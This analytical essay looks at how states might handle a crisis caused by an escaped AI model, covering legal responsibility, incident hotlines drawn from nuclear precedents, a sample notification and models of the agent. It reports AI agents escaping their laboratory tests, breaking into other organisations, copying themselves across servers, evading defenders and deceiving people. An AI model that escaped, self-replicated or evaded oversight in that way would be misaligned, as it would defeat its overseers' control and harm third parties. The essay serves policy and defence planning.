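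Under the United Nations articles, a state must normally demand compliance from the wrongdoer, announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate before it acts, although it may skip the announcement if the matter is urgent. It should, as far as possible, choose measures that it can reverse. If B relies on necessity instead, it may still owe compensation.

### When a company holds the facts

According to FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Hugging Face reported the July 2026 attack to the FBI when most of the explanation was still in OpenAI's records. A government in A's position would also depend on its laboratory to explain the incident, and the laboratory's interests may differ from its own. *Decoding Intentions*, a study of costly signals in AI by the Georgetown University research center CSET, warns that companies' incentives can diverge from those of their home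 states.

A should issue two statements, because the laboratory can explain which model escaped and how, but only the government can account for what its agencies did. Engineers would describe the technical evidence and list what they do not know, and the government would say who had searched for an order to release the model and where they had looked. The statements need to be consistent. If a minister announces a theft in the morning and the laboratory describes an escape in the afternoon, B will suspect that at least one of them is lying.

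A government may also find it hard to deny responsibility for a company's model. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. A rival could reasonably ask why a government with that much influence over releases isn't responsible when a model escapes. But the power to block a release does not give officials control over internal tests, which is where OpenAI's agents escaped.

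Both the company and the government have reasons to conceal an incident. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* lists possible plaintiffs after a breach, including the affected companies, their workers and customers, shareholders and regulators. According to the law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but the law treats a break-in by an AI agent very differently. A company may therefore prefer to blame its model, which gives B another reason to check the story. Not every breach leads to a lawsuit. Hugging Face, for example, decided not to sue.

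A government may want to hide that its most valuable model is missing, that its oversight failed or that one of its agencies was using the system. Suppose it loses 30 points by disclosing the incident, 120 if it is caught covering it up and nothing if the cover-up succeeds. Concealment then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. The government may think discovery is unlikely, since some of the organizations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing. Penalizing concealment more heavily than the incident itself would encourage disclosure, as would leniency for early reports.

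Concealment also makes a later, truthful explanation harder to believe. When Iran's military shot down an airliner in January 2020, officials first blamed a mechanical fault and then admitted human error. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) cites the case as an example of how governments change their account when evidence contradicts it. If A had denied any link to the agent on day 1, B would have good reason to doubt A's claim on day 7 that the incident was an accident.

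### Would the accident defense encourage hidden attacks?

If governments readily accept claims that an AI incident was an accident, an attacker could shut down a rival's ports, blame a runaway model and avoid retaliation. States already hide their role in attacks. IGCC's *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* describes "unclaimed coercion", in which a state harms an adversary to show its resolve but denies involvement or says nothing. Its examples include the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, for which Russia denied responsibility. AI could make a state's role easier to hide. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that attacks by AI may leave fewer clues from human operators and that AI may be better at imitating someone else's attack, though it might also help investigators.

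In Morse and Pratt's survey experiments, Americans and foreign policy professionals read about an unnamed government accused of military aggression or human rights abuses. Support for punishing the government fell if it denied the facts or cited extenuating circumstances. A rebuttal from the United Nations canceled the effect of a denial among the American public, but only part of the effect of extenuating circumstances. Blaming an AI system combines the two kinds of excuse, so a false claim might earn some leniency even after independent experts reject it. However, the experiments did not test AI accidents, and B's own public would probably be less forgiving than an outside audience.

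The accident defense is more useful for sabotage than for coercion. A state that wants concessions has to tell its victim what it wants, which makes the accident story hard to maintain, while a saboteur has no demands to communicate. B should therefore be most suspicious if the damage serves A's interests, A makes no effort to stop it, and similar "accidents" have happened before.

Refusing every accident claim would be worse, because an innocent A would gain nothing by handing over indicators or admitting inspectors, and B would lose the help it needs to stop the agent. B can instead accept the claim only with evidence, and still ask A to pay for the damage. In the running case, ten days of outages cost B $2 billion. If A has to cover that whatever the cause, an attack disguised as an accident makes sense for A only if A gains more than $2 billion from it.

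### State responsibility without intent

International law supports part of this approach. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the articles on state responsibility, explains that only the state's act matters, "independently of any intention", unless the obligation in question requires a mental element. A state is also responsible for its agencies even when they exceed their instructions. If A's military had been running the agent, A could not escape responsibility merely by showing that nobody wanted the ports to close. Pacholska likewise argues that military AI raises no unique problems for the law of state responsibility.

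A private laboratory is a harder case because its conduct normally counts as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, gave it governmental authority or later adopted what it did. A might still have breached a duty of its own. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states must address threats to life in other countries that come from AI developed on their territory. Since nobody has died in the running case, B would do better to rely on the disputed duty of due diligence.

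The main argument for holding a state responsible regardless of intent is that a victim can prove damage much more easily than a secret order. This rule also gives A a reason to supervise its laboratories before an incident occurs. *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) favors objective tests, such as whether the harm would have occurred without the state's conduct and whether the state could have foreseen it. Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, said that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

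However, responsibility for an incident can also justify retaliation. A state that commits a wrongful act may face countermeasures, and a victim that calls the incident an armed attack may claim a right to use force. Just Security's *Drones Over Europe* finds it unclear whether the ban on the use of force covers unintended harm, and the legal scholars it cites disagree with one another. Governments have been cautious in practice. On May 29, 2026, a drone that Romania's president identified as Russian hit an apartment building in Galați and injured two people. He suggested that Ukrainian air defenses had probably knocked it off course, and Romania's military said that it was not an attack on the country. *Drones Over Europe* supports this restraint and adds that Russia may still owe reparations under other rules.

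Strict responsibility could also discourage an innocent A from disclosing the escape. In the first signaling example, sending the signal lowered an innocent A's payoff by 20, and being believed raised it by 50. If admitting the escape adds an expected 35 in compensation, A's total loss is 55, which exceeds the gain, so A does better to say nothing. Reducing the expected compensation to 20 for prompt disclosure would lower the total loss to 40, and A would again do better to disclose.

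The most sensible rule would separate compensation from retaliation. A would owe compensation for harm it should have prevented, even if nobody intended it, and would owe less if it gave an early warning. B could retaliate only if it had evidence that the harm was ordered. This rule is a proposal, not settled law, and it requires a way to judge that evidence. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) calls for a rule against accusations based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test, with sealed submissions to protect intelligence sources. B could not meet such a standard in the first hours of a crisis, but it could still ask for compensation and help.

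## Hotlines and incident notification

To ask A for help, B needs to know whom to contact and whether anyone will answer. In the running case, A's government learned at hour 24 that the weights were missing, six hours before B's unit broke into the servers in A. A could have used those six hours to tell B that the weights had left the laboratory before the attack. But A's officials might well have spent the time working out which ministry in B to contact and who could approve the message.

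An incident channel can shorten that delay because the governments settle such questions beforehand. It can carry technical facts, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, to people who understand them. It is also private, and a confidential message is easier to correct than a televised statement. For example, A might report a theft on day 1 and learn on day 7 that the model had copied itself.

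A channel cannot make a message credible, because an attacker could use the same line, so B would still look for a costly signal. It also cannot make anyone answer. It is hard to tell how much hotlines have helped. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, points out that governments classify most crisis communications and that nobody can observe how past crises would have gone without hotlines.

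### Four nuclear precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams through the Western Union office. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled that the embassy could only hope the messenger would go straight there without stopping to chat with a girl. The two governments set up a direct line the following year, and later agreements added rules about what to report.

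| Agreement | What calls for a message | Main duties | Who communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 US-Soviet hotline | An emergency, as either leader sees it | Keep the line working; deliver messages promptly to the head of government | Heads of government |
| 1971 US-Soviet accidents agreement | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation; unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or interference with those systems; some planned missile launches | Notify the other side at once if there is a risk of nuclear war; try to make one's own weapon harmless | The two governments, mainly over the hotline if the matter is urgent |
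| 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | Notify affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency at once; report the time, place, nature and likely cause; send updates | National contact points that are available at all hours |
| 1987 US-Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | At first, mainly notices of missile launches | Run a center in each capital; hold a joint meeting at least once a year | Permanent staff |

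The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text rather than voice. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), text gave leaders time to read carefully before they replied, and the two governments used the line dozens of times. In an AI crisis, a leaders' line would suit a personal assurance that A's government did not order the attack, but not a list of server addresses, which a head of government cannot assess.

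The 1986 convention followed the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. The convention is a good guide to what a notification should contain. For example, it calls for the "assumed or established" cause, so a government can report before its investigation is complete. However, neighboring countries can detect radiation even if the responsible government says nothing, while they would get no such warning of missing model weights. An AI channel therefore depends much more on the willingness of the government that knows about the problem to report it.

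The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers show how to staff a channel. They exchange routine notices, which keeps the equipment working and gives the staff practice. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that a State Department official directs the American center and a senior military officer serves as deputy. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers for cyber incidents as well.

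The 1971 agreement is the best model for the central duty of an AI channel. It covers unexplained incidents, so neither side has to establish the cause before it sends a message. It applies to accidents with a state's own weapons and to what the state sees on its warning systems, and either side may ask the other for information. It also requires the owner of a weapon to try to make it harmless, much as A should try to stop copies of its model. An AI version would need a lower threshold for notification than a risk of nuclear war. It would also need domestic reporting rules, because private companies hold most advanced models, whereas governments own nuclear weapons.

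The 1971 agreement requires notice of some missile launches. Ruhl proposes an AI agreement based on it that could include advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. But a rival would learn from notice of a training run how far a project has progressed, which could give it more reason to sabotage the project. A first agreement would be easier to reach if it covered only incidents.

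### The US-China record

The United States and China already have several hotlines. They announced a presidential link in 1998, agreed on a defense telephone link in 2008 and added a hotline for cybercrime in 2016. The table shows how attempts at contact between the two governments went in six tense episodes that Freeman and McFarland describe. Not all of these attempts used a hotline.

| Year | Episode | What happened to the contact |
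|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
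| 2020 | Chinese officers feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reassured his counterpart over the defense link |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | The US defense secretary and General Milley could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defense minister refused a call over the defense link |

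Karson and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered in 1999 and 2001. But Freeman and McFarland's account is more specific and suggests that the calls were answered after long delays. Either would be a failure in the running case. If A sent a message at hour 24 and B took 12 hours to answer, the answer would come six hours after B had disabled the servers.

The defense link is slower still, because a call requires 48 hours' notice. If A requested one at hour 24, the two sides would first speak at hour 72.

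Freeman and McFarland give several explanations for Beijing's reluctance. Chinese leaders see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage the United States to take risks near China because it expects to talk its way out of trouble. Chinese strategists also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassuring call would give up some of that leverage. Beijing would rather deal with what it considers the root cause, Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and core interests.

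China's chain of command adds another obstacle. Lower-level officials have little authority, and talking directly to a foreign government could expose them to accusations of foreign influence, so they wait for the top leadership to agree on a response, which may take days. Hu Bo, a scholar at Peking University, also argues that China cannot be as open as the United States because it is militarily weaker.

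These explanations rest on a handful of episodes and the judgment of outside experts, and they may not all apply equally to AI. Central decision-making would probably delay an AI channel as much as any other. The complaint about speeding could also apply if Beijing thought a channel for accidents would let American companies keep running risky tests. The argument about military weakness may matter less, since China's AI laboratories are closer to their American rivals than its navy was to the US Navy in 2001.

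The success in 2020 suggests that China answers when it fears an imminent attack and wants to know what the United States intends. An AI incident could produce the same fear. However, in 1999 and 2001, American officials wanted to talk just after American actions had killed Chinese citizens or contributed to a death. If an American model shut down Chinese ports, the United States would again be calling after causing harm. Modelers should therefore not assume that danger alone will make B answer.

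### The September 2026 agreement

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an AI incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Each government published its own text. The Chinese wording in the table comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The American wording comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

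| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

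"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two texts probably mean the same thing, though a lawyer could read the American text as covering only very advanced systems. Neither passage defines an incident, names an agency or sets a time for a reply. The Chinese statement adds that the two militaries will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

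The idea had been narrower a few days earlier. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, the two sides disagreed about who decides whether a threat is serious enough, and China had not clearly said which agency would handle notifications on its side. A commentary is weak evidence of what negotiators said in private, but the disagreement is likely. If the United States alone could decide what counts as serious, it could demand explanations from China while keeping quiet about its own incidents.

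Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been short and that the November round would take up specific problems. The post lists these as which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what to do if a side fails to report. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promoted the dialogue as a way to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel.

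It is unclear whether the November round took place. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue only as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on his remarks, does not mention the incident channel. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

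The practical terms also remain open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. No response time is public either. A model of a US-China crisis set in December 2026 should therefore treat the channel as promised but not give the players a working line.

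### Designing a channel

Karson and Koh, of the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), published the most detailed design for a channel before the September agreement. They call their recommendations provisional. They propose a bilateral channel because the United States and China lead in advanced AI and two parties can agree more easily than many. Civilian agencies would run it, since political disputes often disrupt military contacts first. It would be voluntary and limited to technical information about shared risks, and both sides would use it regularly between emergencies to stay practiced.

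Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This definition would cover the stopped ports, but it might not cover missing weights before anyone had used them, when an early warning would be most useful. A short list of events agreed in advance, including the loss of a dangerous model's weights, would close this gap. Either side should be free to send a hotline message when it believes a listed event has occurred, without the other's agreement.

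Karson and Koh would also use other channels for clearly hostile incidents that investigators have attributed to a state. That keeps accusations out of the technical exchange, but B suspects from the start an attack by A. If B thought that its suspicion ruled out the hotline, it would not use it when it most needed an explanation. The rule should allow questions about any unexplained incident, as the 1971 agreement does.

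Some dangerous AI errors involve no escaped system. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that in spring 2026 an AI chatbot led US military analysts to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft had taken off for an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the finding. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter. Boarding the ship could have started a crisis, but Washington might have been reluctant to explain the error through an incident channel because doing so would have revealed how it tracks ships. Such cases may fit better in the planned military memorandum.

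Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department send incident notifications for the United States, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. The Chinese counterparts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. The Cyberspace Administration could also take the lead, which would get messages to technical experts faster.

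Duty officers should be able to send a first notification without waiting for a minister. This is a much safer power to delegate than permission to disable foreign servers, because officials can correct a mistaken message. China may find it hard to give junior staff even this much freedom. A standard form that leaders approve in advance would help, since the officer would only fill in facts.

The officers can report only what the laboratory tells them. Karson and Koh admit that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but they would start building the channel anyway because waiting for better systems could take too long. That is sensible as long as nobody expects the channel to detect incidents. In the Australian Medicare case, a perfect line between the two governments would have saved only the few days that passed after OpenAI's late email arrived.

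**Agreeing on the contents.** The form should separate what the sender knows from what it suspects, list what the sender has done and give the time of the next update. The two sides need to agree on definitions in both languages before a crisis. Karson and Koh point to existing frameworks as possible starting points, including one from the OECD for reporting AI incidents. Words such as "theft", "escape" and "loss of control" need particular care because each implies a different cause.

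Acknowledging a message and answering it should have separate deadlines. Freeman and McFarland relay Ruhl's suggestion that a text line include a way to acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior Chinese official could then confirm receipt while the leadership decided what to say. As illustrative targets, the receiving office could acknowledge a message within 30 minutes and answer technical questions within six hours, with no deadline for a political reply.

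We can use the earlier calculation of when B should stop waiting to find how late a notification from A can arrive and still be useful. In that example, B's best choice is to decide on day 4, with an expected loss of $2,598 million. Suppose the notification contains evidence that halves B's remaining chance of choosing the wrong response. The figures below are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

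| Notification arrives | B's best day to decide | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day 3 | 3 | 1,704 | 894 |
| Day 4 | 4 | 1,779 | 819 |
| Day 5 | 5 | 1,975 | 623 |
| Day 6 | 6 | 2,364 | 234 |
| Day 7 | 4, without the notification | 2,598 | 0 |

By day 7, the agent has spread so far that B does better to decide on day 4 without the evidence. B would wait until day 5 or 6 only if it knew that more information was coming, so every message should give the time of the next one.

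In the calculation, a message on day 1 has no advantage over one on day 3, because B would wait until day 3 anyway. Real leaders may be less patient, as B's were when they disabled the servers at hour 30. An early message can also help B slow the agent's spread, a benefit the table does not include.

A modeler should also allow for failure at each step. If the chance that A sends the notification by day 3 is 0.7, the chance that it then reaches the right people in time is 0.8, and the chance that they believe it is 0.5, the channel works with probability

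0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28.

The expected saving falls from $894 million to about $250 million. Improving the equipment so that every message arrives would raise the chance of success only to 0.35. Making the evidence easier to check, so that B believes it with probability 0.8, would raise the chance of success to about 0.45.

Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour. These tests confirm that the equipment works, but not that a warning would get from a laboratory to the other government's decision-makers. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch, for example, apparently never reached the Russian radar crews. A better test would begin with a mock report from a laboratory and measure how long it took to reach the officials in the other country who might order a response.

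The two sides also need something to talk about between emergencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. In a later IAPS proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren would place the notification procedures inside a standing dialogue. The same officials would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information about risks and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the regular US-China military talks on safety at sea that began in 1998. They conclude that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a benefit.

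Yuyuan Tantian's agenda is harder to reconcile with the IAPS design because it calls for some constraint on a side that fails to report, which a voluntary channel lacks. To impose a penalty, one side would need to prove that the other knew about an incident and kept quiet, and a government that feared a penalty for reporting late might not report at all. Starting with a voluntary system and reviewing missed reports in the regular dialogue seems more practical than penalties.

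### A sample first notification

The following message is invented, like the rest of the running case, and its times are illustrative. A sends it at hour 25, without yet knowing whether the missing model caused the outages in B.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Message | AI incident notification 1, State A to State B, hour 25 |
| Known facts | Nine days before your ports stopped, a copy of an advanced AI model left a laboratory in our country without authorization. The laboratory discovered this within the past day. |
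| Not known | We do not know whether an employee, an intruder or the model itself made the copy. We do not know who is running it, if anyone, or whether it is connected with your outages. |
| Danger | The model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks without human help. |
| Action so far | The laboratory is preserving its records. We are searching for copies on servers in our territory. |
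| Evidence attached | A digital fingerprint of the weights; the network address that received the first copy. |
| Requests | Please tell us if you have seen this file or address. If you find attacking servers in our territory, send us their addresses. We will order the hosting companies to disconnect them within three hours and keep the disks intact. |
| Contact | A duty officer and an engineer are available at all hours. |
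| Receipt | Please acknowledge within 30 minutes. A receipt does not mean that you accept this account. |
| Next update | Hour 31, even if we have learned nothing new. |

The notification includes no claim that A is innocent. A's leaders can give that assurance themselves over a leaders' line. If investigators later found a rogue official, the government would have to withdraw the assurance, but the technical facts in the notification would still stand. The notification also does not describe the event as a theft, although A suspects one, so A will have nothing to retract when the logs indicate that the model was responsible.

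The offer to disconnect servers gives B an alternative to its operation at hour 30. B may fear that sending all 40 addresses would let a guilty A move the copies. B could send five first and see whether those machines go offline with their disks intact. If they do, B has some evidence of A's good faith and can send the rest. If they stay online or the data disappear, B has some reason to doubt A and has revealed only five addresses.

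### Objections to a channel

A notification can reveal secrets. B learns from A's message that one of A's laboratories has poor security and that a valuable model is loose on the internet. B might even use the network address to find the weights and keep a copy. A's questions and B's answers also show what each side can detect.

A can limit the loss by sending the fingerprint at once and holding back addresses that B does not need for its defense. It can also disconnect servers on its own territory before describing them. But A cannot remove the risk, because B can usually use any evidence it can check. In the running case, the risk is worth taking, since B recovers a copy of the weights by day 7 anyway. If the weights were missing and nobody had used them, A would have more reason to hesitate, and could send a warning that described the danger but gave no location.

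A government could also lie over the channel. The most useful lie for an attacker would probably be one that delayed the other side's decision, such as a promise that decisive logs will arrive tomorrow. In the waiting example, a false promise that kept B from deciding until day 7 would raise B's expected loss from about $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion. B can protect itself by continuing to isolate its networks while it waits and by limiting how long a promise can delay its decision. A written channel also helps, because it leaves a record that B can check against later evidence. Closing the channel would not prevent such lies, because an attacker could tell them through an ambassador or on television.

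The objection that politics will interrupt the channel has the most historical support. Karson and Koh concede that no US-China channel is immune to this. They think the best protection is for both governments to see similar dangers, because then neither can easily demand concessions for taking part. That shared view is more likely to keep the channel open in ordinary times than when one country's model damages the other.

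Informal contacts can serve as a partial backup to official channels. Unofficial meetings of retired officers and scholars helped convey Chinese fears in 2020, and Freeman and McFarland recommend supporting such contacts alongside official ones. They also note that American and Chinese diplomats kept talking through the 1950s and 1960s, when the two governments did not recognize each other. Those talks were slow and often hostile, so they are a better precedent for maintaining a relationship than for handling a six-hour emergency.

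In the emergency itself, A should write its first notification so that B can use it even if B never replies. The sample does this, since B's engineers can search for the fingerprint without their government agreeing to talk. A can also send the same technical facts through a neutral state or through the two countries' computer emergency teams, whose engineers may still read messages after ministers have stopped taking calls.

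## Which assumptions from nuclear strategy hold for AI

A's first notification is useful because engineers in both countries want the same machines disconnected. Cold War strategists seldom had to plan for a danger that neither superpower controlled, and they built their models on other assumptions that may not hold in an AI crisis.

| What nuclear theory assumes | Does it hold in an AI crisis? | What to change in the model |
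|---|---|---|
| States own the dangerous asset | No; companies own most advanced models | Make the laboratory a player |
| Others can count and locate it | Partly for chips, not for weights | Use a range of possible numbers of copies |
| A launch is unmistakable | No | Let the attack begin before the victim knows of it |
| Leaders know the damage in advance | No | Use a range of losses, including a small chance of a very large one |
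| Both sides can retaliate after a first strike | Yes between nuclear powers, not against the agent | Keep it for the states; track whether the agent has reached military networks |
| Only states act | No | Add the agent, at first as a hazard |
| The parties' interests are opposed | Only in part | Add a loss that both share and a move they can make together |

### Ownership, counting and detection

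Deterrence theory developed while states tightly controlled arsenals that others could physically measure, as Rehman notes in his essay for the Modern War Institute. The leading AI models, by contrast, are built by companies. Rehman warns that in a crisis a company might refuse to share a key technology with its own government, or might accidentally set off a conflict by spying on a foreign rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add an old worry from nuclear security, that someone always fails to receive the order. More people could miss an instruction when laboratories, contractors and hosting companies are all involved.

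The laboratory therefore needs its own moves in the model. In the running case, it could report the missing weights at once, wait for its lawyers' advice, or have its engineers access foreign servers to delete the copies. B would probably mistake the last of these for an operation by A's government.

Copies of an AI model are also harder to count than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium, and Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) notes that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. Copied weights leave no such trace. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which propose monitoring advanced chips instead. One author thinks this could make verification about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control. Others caution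 that chips are not radioactive and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

In a crisis, knowing where the chips are would help B find places where copies could run at speed, but it would not help B find a copy that someone had stored as a file for later. Even a complete list of servers might not be enough to stop every copy. If, for illustration, an operation has a 95 percent chance of stopping each of 40 copies, independently of the others, the chance of stopping them all is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 40, B would need about a 99.7 percent chance of stopping each one.

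Generous and colleagues write that a nuclear attacker could not expect to go unidentified, because satellites detect launches and nuclear material can be analyzed forensically. They fear that AI could remove this certainty by making attacks hard to trace or by producing disinformation that hides the culprit. The certainty was never complete even for nuclear weapons, as the false alarms at NORAD show. But no government could have overlooked a real missile strike on its cities, whereas several organizations that AI agents broke into in 2026 noticed nothing. The model should therefore start when the agent enters B's networks, rather than when the ports stop working, and should choose at random when B finds out.

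### Damage and retaliation

Military planners could roughly estimate what a warhead of known size would destroy, but the damage from an escaped AI model depends on which systems it reaches, and nobody can list those beforehand. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford University research center, compares the danger of AI to nuclear winter, the climatic aftermath of a nuclear war, rather than to the explosions. It warns that equating AI's danger with that of the explosions could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dangers of the arms race. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) likewise stresses the many possible futures between abundance and extinction, in which AI accidents costing millions or billions of dollars are a normal part of life.

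When possible losses vary widely, a small chance of a very large one can change the analysis considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that B loses $200 million a day from the outages and that each day the agent has a 1 percent chance of reaching the power grid and doing $50 billion of damage. That chance adds $500 million to B's expected daily loss. Halving it would reduce the expected loss by $250 million a day, more than reopening the ports would. B's decision may therefore depend mostly on a probability that nobody can measure.

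The ability to retaliate is the most important assumption in nuclear theory. Horowitz and colleagues recall the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's argument that the threat of mutual destruction also gave both superpowers every reason to make accidental war less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the deterrent effect into a formula. Let *V* be the gain from disarming a rival, *π* the chance that a first strike succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of the strike itself. Striking and waiting are equally good when

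*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0, or *V* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*.

With illustrative values of *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile if the gain exceeds about 122. With a 10 percent chance, the gain has to exceed 9,100.

According to the same paper, this protection disappears in a race to AGI because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate. Waiting keeps both sides alive in a nuclear standoff, but in this race it would not make a global catastrophe less likely. This argument depends on AGI bringing absolute dominance, which Mazarr and others doubt. It also applies to the race itself, not to an accident during it. An agent that stops cargo cranes does not disable anyone's missiles, so if A and B are nuclear powers, each can still retaliate against the other.

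The threat of retaliation does not deter the agent, which has no cities to target. Retaliation between the states could also become less certain if the agent entered the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues argue that countries may be more likely to use risky forms of automation when they fear losing the ability to retaliate. A designer should therefore specify whether the agent has reached military networks and what each government believes about this.

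### The AI system as an actor

Even the doomsday device feared during the Cold War had no will of its own. According to Rehman, nuclear security comes down to controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might become autonomous enough to count as an independent actor on the global stage.

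*Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) analyzes AI as a source of threat in terms of capability, intent and control. Intent is probably the hardest of these to establish in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes RAND exercises in which uncontrolled AI agents spread through the world's networks and did not communicate with anyone. Participants had to guess the agents' goals and wanted to know more about the agents' psychology before deciding how to respond.

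A modeler can represent an uncontrolled agent in several ways:

| The agent as | What the modeler must specify | What this captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard, like a disease | How fast it spreads and how fast defenders find it | Growth and the value of early action | The agent may adapt on purpose |
| A player with aims | Its goals, its possible moves and what it knows | Hiding, deception and reactions to defenders | Nobody knows its goals |
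| A third party between two states | How its acts turn the states against each other | False clues and mistaken retaliation | It may have no interest in the quarrel |

Treating the AI system as a hazard is the best starting point because it requires no theory of what the system wants. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because failures combine in ways nobody can foresee. Jackson also compares AI incidents to fires, which can start small and spread quickly if someone is careless.

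Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the agent doubles its servers every day, and that defenders shut down a fraction *f* of them at the end of each day. The number of servers then changes by a factor of 2(1 − *f*) each day, so it falls only if defenders shut down more than half. If they shut down 60 percent each day, 100 servers fall to about 11 in ten days.

**Player.** The hazard model no longer works if the agent changes its behavior in response to the defenders. Suppose it learns which servers they find most easily and moves to others, so that they catch only 40 percent a day. The number of servers then grows from the same 100 to about 619 in ten days.

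Such adaptation is plausible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* notes that AI companies have themselves reported models that deceived people and tried to go rogue. Generous and colleagues add that developers train AI on the methods defenders use to detect malicious behavior, which they compare to giving an adversary one's war plans.

A modeler can treat the agent as a player without knowing its final goal. Agents with many different goals would benefit from continuing to run and avoiding discovery, so the modeler can assume these two aims and leave the others unspecified. A version in which the agent stops once it has finished its task is also worth trying. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve a test, and an agent like that might leave if it found the answer. In that version, B's easiest defense could be to work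 out what the agent is looking for and give it a harmless copy.

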